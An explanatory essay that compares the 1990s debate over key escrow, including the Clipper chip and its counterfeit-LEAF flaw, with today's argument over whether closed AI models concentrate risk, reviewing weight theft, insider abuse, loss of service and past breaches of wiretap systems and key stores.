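# Do Closed AI Models Concentrate Risk? The Argument Against Escrowed Encryption Keys, Applied to AI Providers

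## What are exceptional access and closed AI models, and why are they compared?

Exceptional access is a built-in way for a government to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps the model to itself, so that other people can use it only through a service. People have long argued about exceptional access to telephones, email and messaging apps, while the debate over who should hold the most capable AI systems is much newer. The two are compared because both place something many others depend on in the hands of a few organisations. In the encryption debate, cryptographers objected that a store of spare keys would attract thieves and spies. In 2026, a large number of technology companies raised a similar objection to closed models. How well the objection applies to AI depends on what a key does and what an AI model is made of.

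### Keys, escrow and exceptional access

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can restore it. The key is a number, usually long and picked at random. A common length today is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The scrambling method is usually public, so secrecy depends on the key alone. Anyone who gets a copy of the key can read whatever it protects, and the owner may never find out.

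Suppose that Ana calls Ben on an encrypted calling app. When Ben answers, the two phones agree on a new key for that call, known as a session key, and use it to scramble and unscramble the sound. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a slightly broader term, *ephemeral key*, for a key generated anew each time a cryptographic process runs, such as for each message or session. Each phone also holds a long-lived key, which may stay the same for years. In a modern design, Ben's long-lived key only proves that Ana has reached Ben's phone. The phone network carries only scrambled data, and the phones delete the session key when the call ends.

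In older designs, the long-lived key also protected the session keys, so a thief who stole it could decode every past call that anyone had recorded. Deleting the session keys prevents this, because no key that could decode a past call is left to steal. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes how companies were moving to this design, which engineers call forward secrecy.

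Key escrow gives a third party the means to unlock a call. In the version that Abelson and colleagues examine, Ana's app encrypts the session key a second time, using an escrow agent's public key, and sends this copy along with the conversation. (Anyone can lock data with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it.) To listen, police obtain the encrypted call and show the agent a warrant. The agent then uses its private key to recover the session key, without Ana or Ben noticing. The US government proposed an escrow scheme in the 1990s, built around an encryption device named the Clipper chip.

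Exceptional access is a wider term than escrow. It also covers arrangements in which nobody deposits a key, such as a phone maker that unlocks a seized handset on request or a social network that gives police a direct route to readable messages. The phrase comes from a 1996 report by the US National Academies, which used it to stress that this kind of access was not "included within the intended bounds of the original transaction", here a conversation Ana meant to have only with Ben.

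A thief who steals the escrow agent's private key can decrypt every conversation, including old recordings, whereas a session key unlocks only one. This makes the agent a concentrated target, meaning one store or system whose compromise harms everyone who depends on it. People now apply this part of the escrow debate to AI.

### Weights, providers and the two kinds of model

The AI models behind chatbots consist of a fairly short program and an enormous collection of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running vast amounts of text through the model and adjusting them little by little until the model predicts the text well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of what that money buys ends up in the weights. At two bytes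 each, 100 billion weights make a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive.

To run the model, a computer turns a request into numbers and combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions to produce a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This process is called inference. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do it, even without the developer's permission.

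A provider is a company that holds a closed model's weights and runs the model for customers. When a hospital clerk asks such a model to summarise a letter, the request travels over an encrypted connection to a data centre, where the provider's software decrypts it. The software typically adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions for the model, and a filter may check the request for signs of misuse. Chips loaded with the weights then compute the summary, which a second filter may check before it goes back to the clerk. The provider may keep a record of the exchange. The clerk never receives the weights, but the provider handles the letter in readable form. That access is not exceptional in the 1996 sense, because the provider is a party to the transaction.

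The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights online for anyone to download. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the practical difference from a closed model is that people can run and adapt the model locally "without ongoing dependence on a centralized provider".

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | The provider; customers send in requests | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power |
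| Who can change it | The provider, though some let customers train a version that stays on the provider's machines | Anyone with a copy, and this includes training away the model's refusals |
| Who can watch its use | The provider, which handles every request and answer | Whoever runs that particular copy |
| Who can withdraw it | The provider, for one customer or for all of them at once | Nobody, once copies have spread |

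The last row shows the sharpest difference. Websites that host open-weight models can take down the download page, and Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that such models come with "no undo button". The developer of an open-weight model also can't fix a fault for every user, as the provider of a closed model can. It can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

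There are degrees of access between closed and open models. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels, from models that no outsider can use, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to download. The first four levels count as closed. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that "open" and "closed" are poor labels for a whole AI system, since a developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data, the system prompt or the records of use. That is a fair criticism of much of the policy debate, but the weights matter most for questions about concentrated targets, because who can run a model depends largely on who has its weights.

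A copy of the weights does not make its holder fully independent either. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, an article by a company that insures AI risks, favours models that customers can operate without the original provider, but acknowledges that these customers may still rely on rented cloud computers, scarce chips and outside security updates. Many users of open-weight models don't download them, and instead pay a hosting company to run them. That company can watch its customers and cut them off much as a closed provider can, but they can take the same model elsewhere.

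### The two rival claims

The first claim is that relying on a few closed models repeats the mistake of escrow. A handful of providers hold the strongest models, and hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on them, so one break-in, dishonest employee or bad decision can harm all of these customers at once. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, warns that closed models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a small number of them creates single points of failure, components whose loss stops everything that depends on them. In *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, Marks (2026), a retired US Army general, argues that no commander would accept such dependence in a weapon system or a communications network,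 and adds that a provider can change its model or restrict access to it overnight. Gomes extends the argument to poorer countries, most of which cannot train a leading model themselves. If they can get advanced AI only from a few foreign companies, they become more dependent and can see less of what they depend on, with no guarantee of greater safety in return.

Defenders of closed models reply that central control makes it possible to see misuse and repair faults. A provider that handles every request can notice a customer trying to build a weapon, close the account and correct the weakness the customer exploited. Nobody can do these things once the weights are released. In Anthropic's answer to the open letter, Dario Amodei, who heads the company, wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can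 withdraw them. Amodei also doubts that wide access favours defenders, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years. His position is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, opposes a ban on the category, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, including closed ones. The letter grants that developers cannot control weights after releasing them.

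Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the letter's signatories include chipmakers and hosting companies that earn more when customers run models themselves. Either side's claim could still be true, but these interests are a reason to look for independent evidence.

The letter never mentions escrow. Others draw the parallel openly, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. *America Should Out-Open China*, a newsletter from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, describes the dispute over open weights as a repeat of the first fight over encryption. Its main lesson from the Clipper chip is that criminals would never have used the version with the government's key inside, so the rule would have weakened only honest users. This argument that restrictions bind the wrong people is separate from the argument about concentrated targets, and either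 could hold for AI while the other failed. The opposing side's arguments are also similar in both disputes. Police officials said exceptional access would let them see crimes that encryption hid, and AI providers now say that detecting misuse is a reason to keep weights closed.

### Three dangers

The claim that closed models concentrate risk covers at least three dangers: theft of model weights, abuse by insiders and loss of service. Each requires different evidence, and a provider may be well protected against one but badly exposed to another.

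Weight theft means that an outsider copies the file containing a model's weights. The thief can then run the model anywhere, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently. The relevant evidence is technical, covering how providers guard the file and how skilled an attacker those defences could stop. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. A "leak" reported in the news may not involve stolen weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that a handful of unauthorised people had gained access to a restricted model, reportedly by guessing its location. A provider can shut off access to a model it is running, but it cannot shut off a stolen copy.

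An insider is anyone with authorised access who misuses it, whether an employee or a contractor. Defences against outside intruders do little to stop someone who already has access. Insiders can also abuse their access without taking the weights, by reading customers' conversations or quietly altering the instructions that shape the model's answers. The relevant evidence is who inside a company can do what, whether anyone checks, and how people in similar positions of trust have behaved. A provider could go for years without a successful intrusion and still have poor controls on insiders.

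Loss of service can happen without any secret escaping. The model stops answering because of a technical fault, a business failure or a government order. Armilla describes businesses that lost access to a closed model without warning under government controls and regained it only on July 1, 2026. Theft statistics don't measure how often this happens or how quickly customers recover. That would take records of outages and of what replacements customers had ready. The comparison with escrow is weakest here, because if the escrow agent's offices burned down, the police would lose their access to the call but Ana and Ben could keep talking. Precautions against loss of service can also make the other two dangers worse. A provider that keeps spare copies of the weights in more data centres will survive a fire more easily but will have more places to guard.

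## What did the Clipper chip and "Keys Under Doormats" show?

In 1994, a researcher showed that users of the Clipper chip, the US government's 1993 key escrow scheme, could keep its encryption while blocking police access. This flaw had nothing to do with theft, so it isn't evidence that thieves will steal escrowed keys. The argument that escrow creates concentrated targets comes from a group of cryptographers who wrote about it in 1997, 1998 and 2015, most recently in "Keys Under Doormats". They reasoned from what police wanted such systems to do, and their argument would hold even if the chip had worked perfectly.

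### How the chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a box that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The officials persuaded AT&T, then Blaze's employer, to replace the box's encryption with a new design from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. The government announced the new chip in April 1993 and agreed to buy a significant number of the boxes, which cost more than $1,000 each.

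Before a chip went into a product, technicians programmed it with a 32-bit serial number, an 80-bit *unit key* unique to that chip, and a *family key* shared by all the chips that had to work together. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) allowed technicians to enter these numbers only once, so a chip's unit key never changed.

*Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, names NIST and the Treasury as the two agencies that shared custody of the unit key. (Smid managed the escrow programme, and Denning had reviewed it from outside.) The White House (1993) first announced two keys in two databases, but the finished design split a single key into two components. To rebuild it, a computer compares the components bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Someone with only one component learns nothing about the key, because each missing bit could still be either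 value. Each agency kept its components, in encrypted form, on floppy disks in safes that took two officers to open.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have one of the boxes. When Ana calls Ben, the boxes agree on an 80-bit session key. Ana's chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its own unit key, then adds its serial number and a checksum, a short number calculated from the other data. The chip encrypts all three with the family key. The result is the 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which Ana's box sends to Ben's at the start of the call.

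| Part of the LEAF | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 32 bits | Shows police which unit key to ask for |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Allows anyone with the unit key to recover the session key |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Allows the receiving chip to test whether the field looks genuine |

Ben's chip will not decrypt anything until it has received a LEAF with a correct checksum. Police who wanted to listen in would have worked through four steps:

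1. Record the call, decrypt the LEAF with the family key and read off the serial number.
2. Send the serial number to both agencies, with a certificate that they had legal authority for the wiretap.
3. Receive the two components on disks, which officers from each agency carried by hand, and combine them into the unit key inside a special computer.
4. Decrypt the session key with the unit key, and the call with the session key.

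Both directions of a call used the same session key, so police needed the unit key of only one of the two chips to decrypt the whole call. That unit key would also have decrypted every other call made with the same chip. Police therefore had to erase it when their legal authority expired and confirm the erasure to both escrow agencies. When Denning and Smid wrote in 1994, the agencies had not released any key components for a real case.

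The system depended on users sending the LEAF. The government kept the encryption method, Skipjack, secret and supplied it only inside tamper-resistant chips, because anyone who knew the method could have written software that used it without escrow. Inside the chip, only the checksum enforced escrow.

### The counterfeit field

Ben's chip does not have the unit key of Ana's chip. It can decrypt the LEAF with the family key, but it cannot check whether the 80 bits in the middle contain the session key. It can only compute the expected checksum from the session key and other data it already has, and compare the result with the 16-bit checksum in the LEAF.

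The NSA gave Blaze sample plug-in computer cards, built around a close relative of Clipper, and agreed that he could publish what he found. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) reports that the card rejected a LEAF from an earlier session and a genuine LEAF with any single bit changed, but sometimes accepted random numbers.

When a chip decrypts a random 128-bit string with the family key, it gets another random-looking string, checksum included. Sixteen bits can take 2^16, or 65,536, different values, and only one of them is right. Each attempt therefore has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and finding a string that passes takes 65,536 attempts on average. The sender can test the candidates on their own card. Blaze measured about 38 milliseconds for each attempt, which gives:

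65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

Sixty cards working in parallel would need less than 45 seconds.

An unmodified chip at the other end accepts the counterfeit, so the recipient doesn't have to cooperate. Police who intercept it find a correct checksum, a meaningless serial number and 80 bits of noise where the session key should be. Blaze built a file-encryption program that worked this way.

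Two people who both wanted to avoid escrow had an easier option. The recipient's chip could make its own LEAF for the shared session key and load it, so the sender didn't have to transmit one. Denning and Smid thought this mattered less, because two people who had agreed to evade the police could use some other encryption.

The *New York Times* put the story on its front page, and NIST replied on 2 June 1994. Ferguson (1994), in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, forwarded the reply to a mailing list. NIST accepted the arithmetic, said that the designers had known about the weakness from the start, and explained why the checksum had 16 bits. Manufacturers had wanted no checksum at all, because they worried that a noisy line would corrupt it and block calls. They agreed to one on condition that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits and the serial number took 32,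 up from 25 to leave room for several chip makers, which left 16 for the checksum.

NIST also argued that the attack was of little use on live calls, and Blaze agreed. NIST put the search at 28 minutes, a figure from a May draft that became 42 in the August version. Few callers would wait that long for a connection, and they could not run the search beforehand because the boxes chose the session key only when the call began. Denning and Smid added that the attack could not work at all on AT&T's box, which had no socket for testing candidates and timed out if a valid LEAF did not arrive promptly.

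A delay of 42 minutes may do no harm to email, fax and stored files, so for these uses the NSA planned cards that would pause or lock after too many bad LEAFs. Blaze pointed out that an enemy could lock someone's card by feeding noise into the line. A longer checksum would be sturdier, but enlarging the LEAF to fit it meant re-engineering much of the system. One compromise was to leave 16 bits of the session key out of the LEAF and give the space to the checksum. Police would then have to guess the missing bits, which Blaze thought would take a few seconds with the right hardware.

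The flaw Blaze found let users escape escrow. It exposed no stored keys and didn't help anyone read another person's messages. Blaze wrote that the techniques for exploiting it even made users somewhat safer, because they removed the LEAF as a means of attack. The flaw is good evidence that escrow is hard to impose on people who don't want it. It also suggests that giving a third party access makes a secure system harder to design. The cryptographers made this second point in 1997, noting that the NSA, perhaps the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world, had still produced a design with several faults. The flaw isn't evidence about whether someone would have stolen the keys held by the two agencies.

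Clipper's later history doesn't settle that either. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the escrow system, so the stores of keys were never tested much. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even with a better checksum, because it required special hardware at a time when software encryption cost almost nothing.

However, people had worried about the key stores from the beginning. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) summarises the public comments on the proposal. Nearly all the comments from companies and individuals opposed it, and some warned that the system would not be secure if the keys were not protected. NIST answered that strict procedures for protecting the keys existed but were outside the scope of the rule. The number of opposing comments is weaker evidence of broad opposition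 than it seems, because 225 of the 298 comments from companies and individuals came through one campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

### The argument about concentrated targets

By 1997 the US government had moved on to schemes in which private companies would hold the keys. Eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Blaze, asked what any such scheme would need. Their report, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), was reissued with a new preface (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998). The same eleven and four new colleagues wrote *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015, after the head of the FBI and the British prime minister had begun to call for access to encrypted phones and messages.

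None of these reports sets out the argument about concentrated targets as a list, but it can take this form:

1. To give police access on demand, someone must hold a secret, either one key or a large collection, that opens other people's data.
2. The holder must keep this secret for years, because a warrant may concern an old message.
3. The holder must be able to use it quickly, at any hour, and without telling the person whose data it opens.
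4. The secret opens the data of many people.
5. It is therefore worth far more to a thief or a foreign spy than any one user's key, and can justify an attack that no single user would attract.
6. The staff who run the system already have access to the secret, so greed, ideology or blackmail may lead one of them to misuse it.
7. Escrow therefore adds a danger that was not there before. A single theft or betrayal can expose everyone whose data the secret opens, including people whom no court has ever named.

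"Keys Under Doormats" came from authors who had taken sides. Blaze had found the flaw in Clipper, and another author, John Gilmore, had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation. This matters less than it might, because the first three premises restate what governments were asking for.

The argument establishes that the danger exists, but none of the reports estimates how often an escrow agent would lose its keys. The reports also declined to weigh the danger against the crimes that escrow might help to solve, and the 1998 report left it to supporters of escrow to show that the benefits were greater. Someone could therefore accept all seven statements and still want escrow.

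Critics of the first report objected that it assumed one huge central store. Abelson and colleagues replied that the risks come chiefly from what an access system has to do, and also arise with many small private agents. I think the reply is right about whether the danger exists, but not about its size. If a thousand agents each serve a thousandth of the users, one break-in exposes far fewer people. But there are also a thousand places to guard, and Abelson and colleagues expected some agents to save money on staff and physical security.

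According to the first report, the amount of damage depended partly on design. In the worst design, the agent holds a single private key that opens everyone's session keys, and Abelson and colleagues noted that several commercial products worked almost exactly this way. An agent could instead keep a separate key for each user, but would then have the trouble of distributing them all.

The 1997 paper based its claim about insiders on the general observation that people in sensitive posts had often betrayed their trust and that escrow agents were unlikely to do better. It also said that abuse could become official policy. For example, a national police force might use its access to help its own country's companies.

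Clipper's managers took precautions against dishonest insiders. No single officer could open a safe, the people who programmed the chips could not act as escrow agents, and each agency logged every use of a key. These rules made it hard for one dishonest officer to act alone, but they protected less well against two working together. Denning and Smid describe the safeguards but state that they have not assessed how well these worked.

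### What long storage costs

Forward secrecy, which means deleting session keys after use, removes most of this danger. Abelson and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that it also saves money, because a key needs guarding only for the length of a call rather than for years.

Escrow removes the benefit of forward secrecy, because someone must still be able to decrypt a call if police bring a warrant long after it ended. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues wrote that every known form of third-party escrow was incompatible with forward secrecy. They added that the exposure grows with how far back police want to look. If police want access to a year of old messages, a year of everyone's messages is at risk.

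In Clipper, for example, each session key was used for only one conversation, but the LEAF transmitted a copy of it encrypted with a unit key that never changed. Anyone who had recorded Ana's calls and later obtained her chip's unit key and the family key could have decrypted every recorded call since she bought the device.

Storing keys for a long time also means trusting an organisation that may change. An escrow agent could relax its security, go bankrupt or be taken over by a competitor of its customers. Whoever ends up running it could still decrypt those customers' old data.

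"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) described another problem, which had become more important since the 1990s. Many systems now use a single session key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. If an escrow agent hands over that key, whoever receives it can forge messages as well as read them. Using separate keys would avoid this, but the report said it would double the computing work and give programmers more chances to make mistakes.

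### Why speed defeats the usual safeguards

Engineers usually protect a very valuable key by keeping it offline or splitting it among several holders. Abelson and colleagues did not object to a company keeping a backup of the key to its own archive. They suggested a simpler method for that case, leaving a spare in a bank's safe deposit box. The company will seldom need the spare, can wait for the bank to open, and has no reason to hide the retrieval from its own staff.

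Police wanted something quite different. US rules of the time required an escrow agent to answer a request within two hours, day or night, and a British proposal allowed one hour. In that time, the agent had to:

- confirm that the request came from a real police officer
- check the court order and the dates it covered
- match it to the right user and the right data
- recover the key and deliver it securely
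- record what it had done.

The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might send a request. An escrow agent who noticed something odd would have little time to look into it, and the user, who has the strongest reason to object, would not know about the request.

The deadline also lets thieves get keys by sending a false request instead of breaking into the key store. Agents cannot recognize thousands of officers, so they would have to rely on digital signatures to check requests. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that someone who stole one officer's signing key could use the escrow system to collect many other people's keys.

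Clipper was already under this pressure in 1994. The first version relied on floppy disks, safes and officers who carried the disks in tamper-detecting packages. Denning and Smid describe a planned replacement in which the agencies would keep the key components on workstations and send them to the police over encrypted links. The aim was to decrypt calls within two hours of a valid request. The planners wanted to reduce human involvement, but moving the components online would also have removed the protection of offline storage.

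The planned system still split the keys, though, so the 2015 report overstates the problem when it says that rapid access would make both offline storage and splitting impractical. The more careful 1997 version says that splitting can reduce the risk but at least doubles the agents' costs, and that the equipment for joining the parts and the joined key itself become new weak points.

Clipper fits the more careful version. A set of components stolen from one agency would have been useless, but whole keys existed in two other places. The first was the room where technicians programmed the chips. The official standard called for each agency to generate its own component, but in practice one workstation in that room generated the complete unit keys and both sets of components, using random numbers the agencies supplied. Someone who compromised that workstation could have taken the key of every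 chip in the batch. The second was the police computer that recombined the components, where a thief would have found only the keys of chips under surveillance. Splitting the keys did achieve something, because a heavily guarded room is easier to defend than a network of escrow agents.

Slower access would weaken the argument further. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues considered a scheme in which police post a locked phone to its manufacturer, which opens it and sends back the contents. They objected that the manufacturer would still have to store powerful keys for a long time. That is true, but because the phones arrive by post, the manufacturer could keep those keys in a vault with no network connection. A government willing to wait a week and do without remote access would face a smaller danger than the one the reports describe.

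### Forged certificates and exposed users

Some central secrets do less damage than an escrow key when they leak. In the 1990s several governments wanted to tie escrow to certification authorities, another kind of trusted organisation. The 1997 report explains why the two are different.

A certification authority confirms whose public key is whose. To check that a public key really belongs to Ben, Ana's phone looks for a certificate that the authority has signed with its own private key. The authority never needs to see Ben's private key or anything he has written or said.

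Abelson and colleagues wrote that the only direct damage from the theft of the authority's signing key is that the thief can forge certificates. This is still serious, because the thief could make a certificate that passes off the thief's own public key as Ben's, place a computer between Ana and Ben, and listen to their next conversation. But the thief has to do this live for each connection and risks being noticed. The thief also can't decrypt Ana and Ben's earlier conversations if their phones have deleted the session keys.

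An escrow agent holds keys that can decrypt its customers' data, so a thief who steals them may be able to read every customer's secrets. The thief doesn't have to interfere with anyone's connection, and can quietly decrypt recordings made years ago. After a forgery, users can stop trusting the stolen signing key and the authority can issue new certificates. But after a theft of escrow keys, new keys would protect only future messages, not those the thief has already copied.

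For the same reason, the authors objected to putting signing keys in escrow. A person who loses a signing key can cancel it and get another, and police don't need the key to eavesdrop. If an escrow agent keeps a copy, a thief who steals it can sign contracts in the owner's name, and the owner can plausibly deny signing the genuine ones.

### Access without keys

*Keys Under Doormats* briefly extends its analysis to systems that give police direct access to readable data. Police had asked social networks for a fast, automated way to search users' messages. These companies can already read the messages, so they have no decryption key to put in escrow. They would instead have to build a way for police to get in, and Abelson and colleagues warned that intruders and dishonest staff could use it too. They cited a break-in at Google, where Chinese agents had got into a database of surveillance targets.

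Most of the numbered argument still applies after this change. The secret in premise 1 becomes a password or another credential that opens the entrance. It must still work quickly and without the user's knowledge, and it still gives access to many people's data, so thieves and insiders have the same reasons to want it. The point about losing forward secrecy no longer applies, because the company was already keeping readable copies. The harm is still the exposure of what people have written and said, whereas a stolen copy of a model's weights would not in itself reveal any customer's messages.

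## Have central stores of secrets been broken into?

Hackers and dishonest employees have repeatedly broken into central stores of secrets since the 1990s. None of the cases below involves an escrow agent, because few people ever used escrow. The cases involve systems that resemble escrow in some way: the wiretap equipment that phone companies run for the police, lists of people under surveillance, and keys that control who can log in. Abelson and colleagues described the first four cases in 2015, and official inquiries and news reports cover the later ones.

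| Case | What the intruders reached | Who they were | How long it lasted | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom Italia, 1996–2006 | The ability to tap phones | Insiders | About ten years | About 6,000 people |
| Vodafone Greece, 2004–05 | The wiretap function of a telephone switch | Unknown | Ten months | 100 senior officials |
| Google, reported in 2013 | A database of surveillance targets | Chinese agents | Unclear | Unclear |
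| RSA, 2011 | Secret numbers inside login devices | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A signing key for email accounts | A group linked to China | May and June, perhaps with preparation since 2021 | More than 500 people in 22 organisations |
| US phone companies, revealed in 2024 | Wiretap requests, call records and private communications | Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group | Several years | About 150 prominent people, plus customers whose call records the group stole |
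| FBI, 2026 | Records of whom surveillance targets phoned | Unknown, with a suspected link to China | Unclear | Surveillance targets, number undisclosed |

### Phone taps in Italy and Greece

Phone companies in many countries must be able to copy a customer's calls to the police when a court orders it. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled wiretaps that no court had ordered. The 6,000 targets included politicians, judges, journalists and business leaders, and the motive seems to have been money, possibly through blackmail. Abelson and colleagues conclude that no major business or political deal in Italy was truly private. The number of targets doesn't support so broad a conclusion, since they made up about one in 10,000 of the population. But the case is strong evidence that some staff will misuse the access their jobs give them, and it shows that they can do so for years.

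In the Greek case, Vodafone Greece had bought a switch, the machine that connects calls, from Ericsson without any wiretapping capability, but an upgrade in 2003 added one. Because Vodafone hadn't bought the capability, it also lacked the features that went with it, such as a way to audit its use. Someone turned the wiretaps on and listened to the prime minister, the heads of the defence and justice ministries and dozens of other officials. Vodafone discovered this only after some text messages failed to arrive. Investigators worked out how the intruders had done it but never established who they were.

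The intruders in Greece used a function designed for the police and didn't need to steal a key. Abelson and colleagues saw this danger in any system that gives police direct access to readable data. A supporter of exceptional access could fairly reply that the real fault was the missing audit, and that a company which knew it had a wiretap system would have watched it. That reply is weaker for Italy, where members of the company's own staff misused the system.

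### Salt Typhoon and the US wiretap systems

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 US law, requires phone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024, news outlets reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into several of these companies. The group is widely known as Salt Typhoon, the name Microsoft gave it.

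That November, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) released the first detailed official finding in a joint statement. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. They had also copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reported that the hacks affected about 80 providers in the United States and abroad, and that the hackers reached the communications of about 150 prominent people.

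The evidence doesn't show that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems built for police. A senior FBI official told reporters, including Nextgov/FCW, that those systems were one of several targets and not necessarily the way in. At two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. Phone companies would hold call records and carry unencrypted calls even without a wiretap law, so a foreign spy agency would have wanted to get into them anyway.

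The wiretap systems did at least some extra harm, because the hackers copied information about court-ordered surveillance that would not otherwise have been there. The systems may also have helped the hackers spy on calls. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that access to them let the group target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 election campaign. However, the FBI and CISA listed the private communications and the wiretap information as separate losses and did not say that one had led to the other. In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) noted that nobody had publicly disclosed the hackers' methods or the exact systems they had targeted.

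Later findings suggested that the campaign was larger and the defences weaker than first thought. According to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025), the intrusions went back to at least 2019, and the FBI had told at least 600 organisations that the hackers were interested in their systems, though not all of them were necessarily broken into. A technical advisory released the same day, NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), traces the activity back to at least 2021. It says that the hackers were having considerable success with publicly known flaws, and that investigators had not seen them use any previously unknown ones. Defense One adds that manufacturers had issued fixes for some of these flaws, which dated back to 2018, but many phone companies never installed them.

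*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report that CISA commissioned in 2022, which found that intruders could readily compromise US phone networks from anywhere in the world. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that if CISA had published it at once, Congress could have required better security in time to prevent the hacks. His claim is hard to verify. One weakness in the report concerned an old signalling system that phone networks use, but two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not used that system to break in. One of them said they had used it only for some early scouting.

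Salt Typhoon is therefore evidence of carelessness as well as of concentration, since companies that had installed the available fixes would have been harder to enter. But an escrow scheme would have to rely on organisations as they actually behave, and US regulators have struggled to change that behaviour. According to EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in January 2025 that CALEA obliges phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It reversed the ruling that November, under a new administration. Decipher's *Government, Private Sector Officials Mull Telecom Security Woes* (2025) quotes the FCC as calling the ruling "unlawful and ineffective" and saying that the companies had since improved their security.

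### Lists of surveillance targets

Foreign spies have also sought records of whom the police are watching. Abelson and colleagues presume that the Chinese agents who got into Google's database wanted it for counterintelligence. A spy agency that finds its own people on such a list knows they have been discovered and can warn them or call them home.

In a newer case, the FBI began investigating unusual activity in one of its own systems on February 17, 2026. The system stores records of which numbers a target's phone has called and which have called it. These records do not include what anyone said. People familiar with the notice to Congress told Nextgov/FCW that the breach had exposed targets' phone numbers. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the system also held personal details of people under investigation, and that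 the intruders got past the FBI's controls through the equipment of a supplier, a commercial internet company. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm.

In November 2026, *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach* (Stevenson, 2026) described a possible second intrusion, this one into the national database police use to check warrants and criminal histories. That database isn't a wiretap system, and the FBI has not publicly confirmed the breach.

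Much of the escrow debate concerns whether companies could protect the keys, but the keys also have to reach the police, whose own computer was one of Clipper's weak points. The February breach at the FBI shows that intruders can get into a police system of roughly this kind, even at an agency whose work includes catching foreign spies.

### Stolen keys at RSA and Microsoft

The security company RSA sold small devices that display a changing code, which the owner types in along with a password when logging in. Each device calculates its codes from a secret number called a seed, and the computer that checks the login uses the same seed to calculate the code it should receive. In 2011 thieves stole seeds from RSA. Anyone with a device's seed can produce its codes without the device, but would still need the owner's password.

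This is probably the closest case to escrow. One company held secrets for many customers, and a single theft weakened the protection they had bought. Abelson and colleagues considered the theft far more serious than North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony, which got much more attention. The main difference from escrow is that a seed doesn't decrypt anything, so a customer can make a stolen seed useless by replacing the device.

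The Microsoft case involved a stolen signing key. When someone logs in to a hosted email service, the service checks who they are and issues a digital token, which the mail servers trust because the service has signed it. A thief with the signing key can forge tokens for other people. In May and June 2023, a group known as Storm-0558 used the stolen key to get into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Duo's *CSRB Microsoft should refocus on security after cloud intrusion* says the operation may have begun as early as 2021.

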